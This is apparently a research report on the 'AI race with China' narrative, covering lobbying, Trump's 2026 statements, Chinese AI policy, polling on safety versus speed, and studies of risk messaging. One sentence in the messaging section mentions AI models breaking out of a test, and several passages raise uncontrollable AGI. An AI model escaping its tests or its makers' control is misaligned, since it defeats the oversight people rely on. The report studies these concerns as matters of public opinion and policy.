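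People who feared AI itself helped bring this about. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind the chip controls. It also reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. So it would be wrong to tell an audience that only people who dismiss AI risk promoted the race with China.

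The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed its definition of winning. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The change matters most for chips. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both say they want America to win, but Anthropic wants to keep chips away from China, which makes sense if AGI is close and decisive. Selling chips to China makes sense if the goal is market share, and Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

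The story has also drawn more critics. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology in which writers from diplomacy, national security, civil rights and economics question whether AI is a zero-sum contest.

### What companies have asked for

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the tech industry has used the story of a race against China to promote policies such as export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the paper, and Hashim is Transformer's editor, so the two are best treated as one body of evidence. Liu follows the story's history through advertisements, testimony, company submissions, contracts, donations and officials' previous jobs, and adds interviews with specialists on China.

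In 2018 a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg had brought to a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he was ready to reply that "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big tech companies. A year earlier, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

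In 2021 the industry used the same argument against a package of antitrust bills. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that the bills would threaten national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then made similar points in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big tech companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that opponents of a federal data protection law and an AI accountability bill also cited the race.

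By 2024, opponents of AI safety legislation were using the argument. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

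Military suppliers had the most direct interest in the story of an AI race. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million.

All this is good evidence of what companies wanted, but much weaker evidence that telling the story got it for them, because the Pentagon might have bought the same software anyway. The argument also failed to persuade Biden, who signed an order in July 2021 declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home rather than tolerance of American monopolies. A company that profits from a warning may still believe it, and the warning may be right.

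### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, explains why the AI race story is so useful to opponents of regulation. It rests on what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. On this view, every month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. A lobbyist can then oppose a safety test by saying that it takes time and China won't wait, without having to show that the test is useless or the danger imaginary.

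Abiri accepts that AI raises national security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them, not whether the race is real. He thinks deregulation would solve them only if three things were true.

Abiri questions three assumptions that the case for going faster with fewer rules depends on. He doubts that the lead gained would last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also doubts that rules slow companies down a great deal, and thinks clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty about who is liable when something goes wrong. Finally, he expects speed to make the country less safe overall, by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier soon and biological weapons easier later, and eventually by producing AGI that its makers can't control.

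Abiri argues persuasively against the idea that rules and security always conflict, but parts of his case are weaker than his tone suggests. Someone who believes that the first country to reach AGI wins everything will see a 2 percent gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri also acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns environmental law. A car exhaust standard gives engineers a target to design for, whereas a rule that holds back a finished AI model for six months delays its developer by that long.

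The word "mutually" in his title refers to a cycle in which each country's haste gives the others a reason to drop their own safeguards. The United States fits this pattern better than China does. In 2025 Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that supporters said the country needed to beat China. In the years when American lobbyists were warning that antitrust law would help Chinese companies, Beijing was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. It was also expanding its data protection rules, and by 2025 it had spent two years on a general AI law. These measures don't make Chinese regulation adequate, but they do make the claim that China won't regulate a poor reason for the United States not to.

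### Trump's version

President Trump is now the most prominent person telling the story. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and said that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

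The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't define winning. A general can take it to mean military superiority and a chip salesman market share, which may be why it appeals to people who disagree about much else.

The next day Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). He then became less dismissive. On 4 October he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust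 regulation", according to Bloomberg in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

Over about ten weeks, Trump went from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it, though competition with China still limited how much management he would allow. This position is a milder form of Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice, and a listener who believes AI is dangerous can accept it quite easily.

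Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had used safety as an argument for winning the race. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation.

### Could talk of a race start one?

Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh both warn that the race story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which China starts racing because Americans keep saying that it already is. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that Beijing wasn't initially trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else, that it later started trying, and that American words or actions were the reason. That last point would be the hardest to establish, since China has plenty of its own motives for wanting powerful AI.

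Chinese policy documents support the claim that Beijing has had other priorities. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to Silicon Valley's AGI. China's main economic planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine.

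The government's conduct is mostly consistent with this. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Liu considers necessary for a serious state push towards AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy and are not pursuing AGI. Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

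The spending figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and capital and might spend far more if they could. The leaders of several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do want AGI. A secret programme also wouldn't appear in public documents. Still, a government that wanted to mobilise a whole country for AGI would probably have told its officials by now.

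The best evidence of a Chinese reaction concerns chips. Chan says China now has a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips, and that two rounds of American restrictions, under Trump and then Biden, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

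This supports only part of the prophecy. China founded its two largest chipmakers by 2000 and set itself ambitious chip targets in 2014, so the restrictions sped up an existing effort. Beijing was also responding to lost supplies, and would presumably have done the same if nobody in Washington had used the word "race". Race talk is linked to the chip programme indirectly, because fear of losing to China helped to produce the controls, which in turn helped to produce the programme. More chips would make a later race to superintelligence easier, but they aren't evidence that China has entered one.

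There is much less evidence about the effect of words alone. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant pointed out how hard this made things for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but if that happens often, race talk could weaken the people in Beijing whom advocates of a slowdown most need. Race talk hasn't ruled out diplomacy. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported on 17 September, four days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, that AI governance was likely to be on the agenda when he met Xi Jinping the following week.

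People who see China as a serious competitor reply that it can compete seriously without pursuing AGI. Chan agrees that AGI isn't Beijing's goal, but describes several other races to make AI cheaper, get more people using it and put it into robots and vehicles. China is ahead in some of them. Developers download Chinese models more than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. China's military and security agencies want AI for attack and defence.

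Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, is more alarmed. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, he says that Chinese actors steal trade secrets, tamper with American training data and copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, a method called distillation. Chan also takes distillation seriously, but says it can't fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise that Chinese labs have made real advances. These replies are a fair answer to anyone who says that competition with China is imaginary, but they don't show that Beijing is racing to superintelligence.

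Aschenbrenner's reply is harder to test. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI once its importance became obvious, so he could accept everything in the policy documents and still think a race was coming. If Beijing does launch a crash programme, he could say he predicted it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could say Americans provoked it. The timing might help show which explanation is right. A programme that followed new American restrictions would suggest provocation, while one that followed a sudden leap in AI capabilities would suggest that Beijing had drawn its own conclusions.

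## What do people want when AI safety is set against falling behind China?

Many voters want to win an AI race with China, as the politicians and companies that invoke one generally assume. But most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, and when pollsters make them choose between caution and speed, a majority usually chooses caution. The size of that majority depends on exactly what pollsters ask, and it may disappear when they say that caution would mean falling behind China.

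### Speed and danger

Sixty-four percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The survey covered 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll had put the "too fast" share at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two pollsters can easily differ by seven points, so the gap isn't good evidence that worry fell over the summer.

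Other pollsters asked that month about the dangers of AI. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and they want to slow development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a Politico poll reported in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

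These polls were all taken within weeks of the companies' calls for a slowdown, so the answers may partly reflect alarming news. But worry was already widespread in June, when 52 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

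People may have misuse in mind more than loss of control when they think about the dangers of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm autonomously. This matters for anyone arguing for a slowdown, because people who mainly fear misuse have a reason to want America ahead of China. The misuser might be Chinese. Which country leads should matter much less to people who mainly fear loss of control.

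### How much people want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June. In it, 43 percent said it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it is somewhat important, and 22 percent said it is not too or not at all important.

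RAND found what looks like much more enthusiasm. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) describes a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Their concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38 percent at 10 and 72 percent at 6 or above. RAND concluded that the public sees winning the race as a top national priority.

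Much of the gap between 43 and 72 percent comes from how strong a view each organisation counted. Adding the people who told Pew Research Center that leadership was "somewhat" important raises its figure to 77 percent. In 2025, Gallup found that 79 percent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. The three surveys roughly agree that about three-quarters of Americans care at least somewhat about leading. Around four in ten care a great deal. A speaker could truthfully quote either number, but the two would give an audience opposite impressions.

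RAND's data don't fully support its conclusion about priorities. A respondent can give every goal a 10, so a high score for one goal doesn't show that people put it ahead of the others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which people rated several goals for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar order in a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that, unlike AP-NORC, had an obvious interest in the result. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading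 China in technology.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah and one of the people AP interviewed, rejected the race argument. She summed it up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it", and couldn't see why that meant America had to be less humane about AI.

In a Pew Research Center survey, only 12 percent of Americans said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36 percent said China was, 18 percent said the two were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Amodei, by contrast, estimates that American companies lead by some months. The impression that America isn't ahead predates the chatbot boom. In an earlier survey reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 percent of those who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those who rated America's.

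Thinking that China is ahead doesn't seem to make people more eager to race. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say China leads (43 to 30 percent), and women are more likely than men (41 to 31 percent), yet Democrats and women care less about American leadership. The belief does make questions about "losing America's lead" harder to interpret, because only about one respondent in eight is confident that the country has a lead. Someone who thinks China is ahead may take a proposal to slow down as a proposal to stop trying to catch up.

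### When people have to choose

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That is a large majority for a question that names China, but the question didn't say that a careful approach would mean falling behind. Respondents could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

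The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Sixty-nine percent wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for safety, and 19 percent on helping American companies develop AI quickly (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The question's introduction mentioned staying "ahead of foreign competitors", but neither option did. The safety option also listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as things a review might catch, while the speed option had no comparable list of benefits.

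*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted between 3 and 7 April, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede America's lead to China. The polling firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Politico's respondents, by contrast, split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity.

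| Poll | What people judged | Price of caution in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | None | 64% "too fast" |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | The importance of US leadership | None | 43% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against |
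| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | None stated | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety review, or helping companies develop AI quickly | None stated | 69% review, 19% speed |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
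| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Support for caution looks weakest when the question makes the trade-off clearest, though the polls differ in too many other ways to prove this. The Change Research and Politico results may also be closer than they seem. Neither Swartz nor Goddard gives percentages for the trade-off, and a "majority" could be 52 percent while a "split" could have 48 percent on one side. If the difference is real, this may be because "stricter rules" sound like a burden on companies, while "slowing down" sounds like a decision for the whole country to lose ground.

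America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, came closest to isolating the effect of mentioning China. In an undated survey, it asked the same people about AI policy before and after raising the prospect of China becoming the world leader. Support for limiting rapid development fell from 66 to 50 percent, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. Respondents still preferred limits, but by 17 points instead of 47.

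That is a big change for one conversation. But everyone in the survey heard about China, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster was looking for. The shift could also have been short-lived. The group is open about why the finding is useful, advising readers that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions".

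The alternative offered can matter more than a mention of China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 63 percent of respondents preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21 percent did when the other choice was mandatory safeguards. A campaigner could quote the first number to claim that the public wants a ban, and an AI company could quote the second to claim that it doesn't. Together, the results suggest that most voters want rules and would accept a temporary ban if the only alternative were no regulation.

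The institute also found that 84 percent of respondents agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure that the risk was addressed. But the survey statement presented the danger as a fact before proposing a response, and few people will oppose addressing a serious risk. The result is weak evidence of what they would give up to address it.

Another of its questions offered a different choice, which can make the same voters look hawkish. Seventy-one percent prioritised keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritised developers' freedom to innovate. Sixty-four percent supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries. These answers are compatible with the 69 percent who preferred safety review, since someone can want American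 models tested and American chips kept out of China, which is close to Amodei's position.

### Party, age and sex

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI and worry less about how fast it is developing. Fifty-four percent of Republicans told Pew Research Center that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. So although most Republicans think leading is very important, a majority still wants a slower pace.

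The partisan gap narrows when the question is about control. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Republicans also chose safety review over fast development by 62 to 23 percent. The institute calls partisan differences on its main safety items "negligible". That is fair for the off switch but would be misleading about competition with China, where Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

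Views on the importance of AI leadership differ even more by age than by party. According to Pew Research Center, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Thirty-six percent of the under-30s called it not too important or not important at all, and they were the only age group in which that view was more common than calling it extremely or very important. RAND also found that older people rated leadership higher, as did men and people who said they knew more about AI. Knowing more about AI made no difference to how much people worried about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from feelings about China in general.

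It is less clear whether young people are more worried about AI. People under 30 were more concerned about its speed than people over 60 in the AP-NORC survey, and more likely to favour a careful approach in the Fox News poll. But the AI Policy Institute found that only 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. The institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC draws a random sample, which may explain part of the difference. The questions also differ, and a 25-year-old who enjoys using AI can still think that companies are building it too fast. Appeals to beat China would probably persuade young people less than other age groups, but that doesn't mean appeals to fear would persuade them more.

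Men were keener than women to lead in AI, by 50 to 36 percent in Pew's survey, and women were more likely to favour caution in the Fox News poll.

### Opinion in other countries

The broadest evidence from outside the United States is a seven-country experiment from December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on government or company authority, and worked at the national or international level. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

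People chose safety proposals roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was about four times the effect of the other two features, but much smaller than the 80 to 20 split in the Fox News poll. Respondents in a conjoint experiment weigh several features at once, so they may accept a less cautious proposal because they like something else about it, as they might in a real election.

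The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, even though they were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from new technology. Across all seven countries, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned further towards safety, and left-right ideology made no difference.

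The study doesn't test the race argument, since "innovation" isn't the same as beating a rival. Its finding on international regulation is more relevant. People in five countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Public support for international regulation is therefore lowest in the two countries that any deal to slow down would need most.

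American polls don't show much more enthusiasm for a deal with China. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 55 percent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed it. Republicans were more doubtful, at 49 to 33 percent. But the question was about coordination with allies, and China came up only in the opponents' argument, as an adversary that would carry on without restrictions. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent said they didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A person who distrusts the party could still support an agreement that inspectors could verify, but neither pollster asked about that.

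### Does talk of a race change opinion?

Separate polls can't show how many people want both to slow AI down and to lead in it. If 64 percent think AI is moving too fast and 43 percent think leadership is very important, anywhere from 7 to 43 percent of the public could hold both views. Researchers have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in an experiment that they published in 2019, with 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China, with both countries spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. One group then went straight to the questions. The others each read one of three short news articles:

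- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

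People then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on joint research or common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between their answers was -0.05, where -1 would mean that the more someone supported one policy, the more they opposed the other. People's views on military investment therefore barely predicted their views on cooperation. Each statement included a drawback of the policy, but nobody had to choose between the two, and many people evidently saw no conflict. This may also be why majorities of the same public supported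 both safety rules and a strategic advantage in the 2026 polls.

The nationalist article and Hawking's did little to change readers' views. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. Its readers were less supportive of military investment, but not measurably more supportive of cooperation. They agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed with the two about equally.

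GovAI says that the article reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", which probably means 0.27 of a point on the answer scale. The survey's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, doesn't settle this, because for this experiment it gives only correlations and the share of people who answered "don't know". But it reports other effects from the same survey in scale points, including one on a five-point scale. If the arms-race answers also used a five-point scale, the article moved its readers about a quarter of the way from one answer to the next. With roughly 500 people in each group, a shift of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than "27%" makes it sound.

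GovAI also reports that these readers were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was -0.12 in their group and -0.06 in the group that read no article, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. It still makes sense to test messages that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely, as GovAI recommends, because people who see no trade-off have no reason to give anything up.

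The experiment can't reliably predict how Americans would react to these messages now. Its participants hadn't used ChatGPT, and they were told about a race for weapons and surveillance, with no mention of superintelligence or loss of control. Musk now runs one of the competing companies and is a far more divisive figure, so the same quotation might repel people it once persuaded. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of describing AI as a race, because even the group that read no article had just been told that an arms race was beginning. That may be why the nationalist article added so little. To measure this effect in 2026, researchers would need a group that hears nothing about China before answering.

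In a more recent experiment, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025, *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*) reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with America in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These people were more willing to share their personal data with private companies than those who received no reminder, and more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI. Men and people with a college education reacted most, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason.

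People who thought about a foreign rival became more willing to give up a protection of their own. This is close to the trade-off in the American polls, although the protection here was privacy rather than the safety of superintelligence. The finding also adds a little to the thin evidence on whether words alone affect China, though only for the public, not the government.

Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu are studying whether rivalry between countries affects which technologies people will accept. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, their conference poster, covers the only part done so far, a pilot with 199 Americans. Participants read about a technology such as an AI chatbot and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Average support was 3.5 for advanced domestic technology and 2.6 for advanced technology from a competing country, compared with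 about 3 overall. The averages also show more support for technology from friendly countries than from competitors, but one regression seems to show the reverse, and the sample is too small for either result to be reliable. A preference for American chatbots over Chinese ones also doesn't show how fast people want America to build its own. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China to compare how they react to the same descriptions.

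## Do warnings of catastrophe work better than talk of everyday harm?

When researchers ask people which message they find more compelling, messages about everyday harms such as lost jobs easily beat warnings of catastrophe. But these warnings make many people more worried, at least straight after they hear them. A true story about AI models breaking out of a test also seems to have persuaded people who had dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. None of these studies compared how much each kind of message increases support for slowing the AI race, which is what advocates of a slowdown most need to know.

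Some people object to talk of catastrophe because they think it is speculation that distracts from harm happening now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Others fear a catastrophe themselves but think that warning of one is a bad way to recruit the public.

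### The case for everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they advise campaigners to talk about other things first. They argue that lobbies and officials mostly decide what happens when the public ranks an issue low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57 percent worried about what AI would do to jobs and 60 percent about what it would do to relationships. A campaigner could start from those worries instead of trying to create a new one.

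The researchers then tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

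Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well, however they were worded. Existential risk came last. It was last or second-last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six, so the paper's summary exaggerates when it calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

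### What a best-worst test measures

This method is known as best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. One simple score for a message is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as best minus the share in which they chose it as worst. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times, so a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would have scored about 20 percent. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

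In RAND's ratings, a respondent could give every goal a 10. A best-worst test prevents this by forcing people to choose, but it always ranks some message last, even if every message works.

Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for safety rules by 9 points, one about children by 8, one about weapons by 7 and one about extinction by 6. All four would be worth using, but people who judged them accurately would call the extinction message the worst every time the four appeared together, giving it the lowest possible score. The ranking would look the same if all four messages put people off and the extinction message did so most. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure people's opinions before and after they saw the messages, or compare them with people who had seen none, so their test can't distinguish these cases. It also relies on people knowing what would move them to act.

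Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message can also pull down a theme's average. A single message lowered the mental health average. It described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

The test is decent evidence that more people would stop to read a leaflet about jobs than one about extinction, but much weaker evidence that the extinction leaflet would fail to persuade those who read it.

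### Why extinction might be hard to sell

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of existential risk:

- People avoid thinking about death. Reminders of it make them defensive and more attached to what they already believe, so a warning that everyone will die may lead them to dismiss the warning.
- People underestimate exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and keep doubling, the 30th square needs more than 500 million grains, far more than most people would guess. A forecast of rapidly accelerating AI may therefore feel unrealistic.
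- People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Psychologists have tested all three ideas in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any of them on messages about AI, and they call this part of their argument "inferential". The message test can't show which explanation is right because it didn't measure anxiety about death or how well people understood growth.

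The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits badly with some of its proponents' own evidence. They report that Google searches about AI regulation stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage linked a chatbot to a teenager's suicide. That news was about death, yet people went looking for more of it. A famous 2023 statement about extinction, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, had no comparable effect. Poor intuition about growth can't fully explain the weak response either, since a plain warning that AI might kill everyone doesn't require the reader to imagine anything doubling.

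The lack of a personal reference fits better, though "personal" may be too narrow. One audience the researchers recommend to campaigners is the "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people across the five countries who vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, even though they think their own jobs are fairly safe from AI. Such people may mainly need something real to picture. The researchers make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities.

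### Warnings that changed opinions

Warnings of catastrophe look more effective in studies that measure opinions before and after the warning. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, showed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands an article or video about AI and human extinction, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

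The study found no rise in support for military involvement in AI, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that describing AI as immensely powerful will make people want their own army to have it first. But like the survey by America's New Majority Project, the study had no control group, and Georgiadis didn't measure how long the change lasted.

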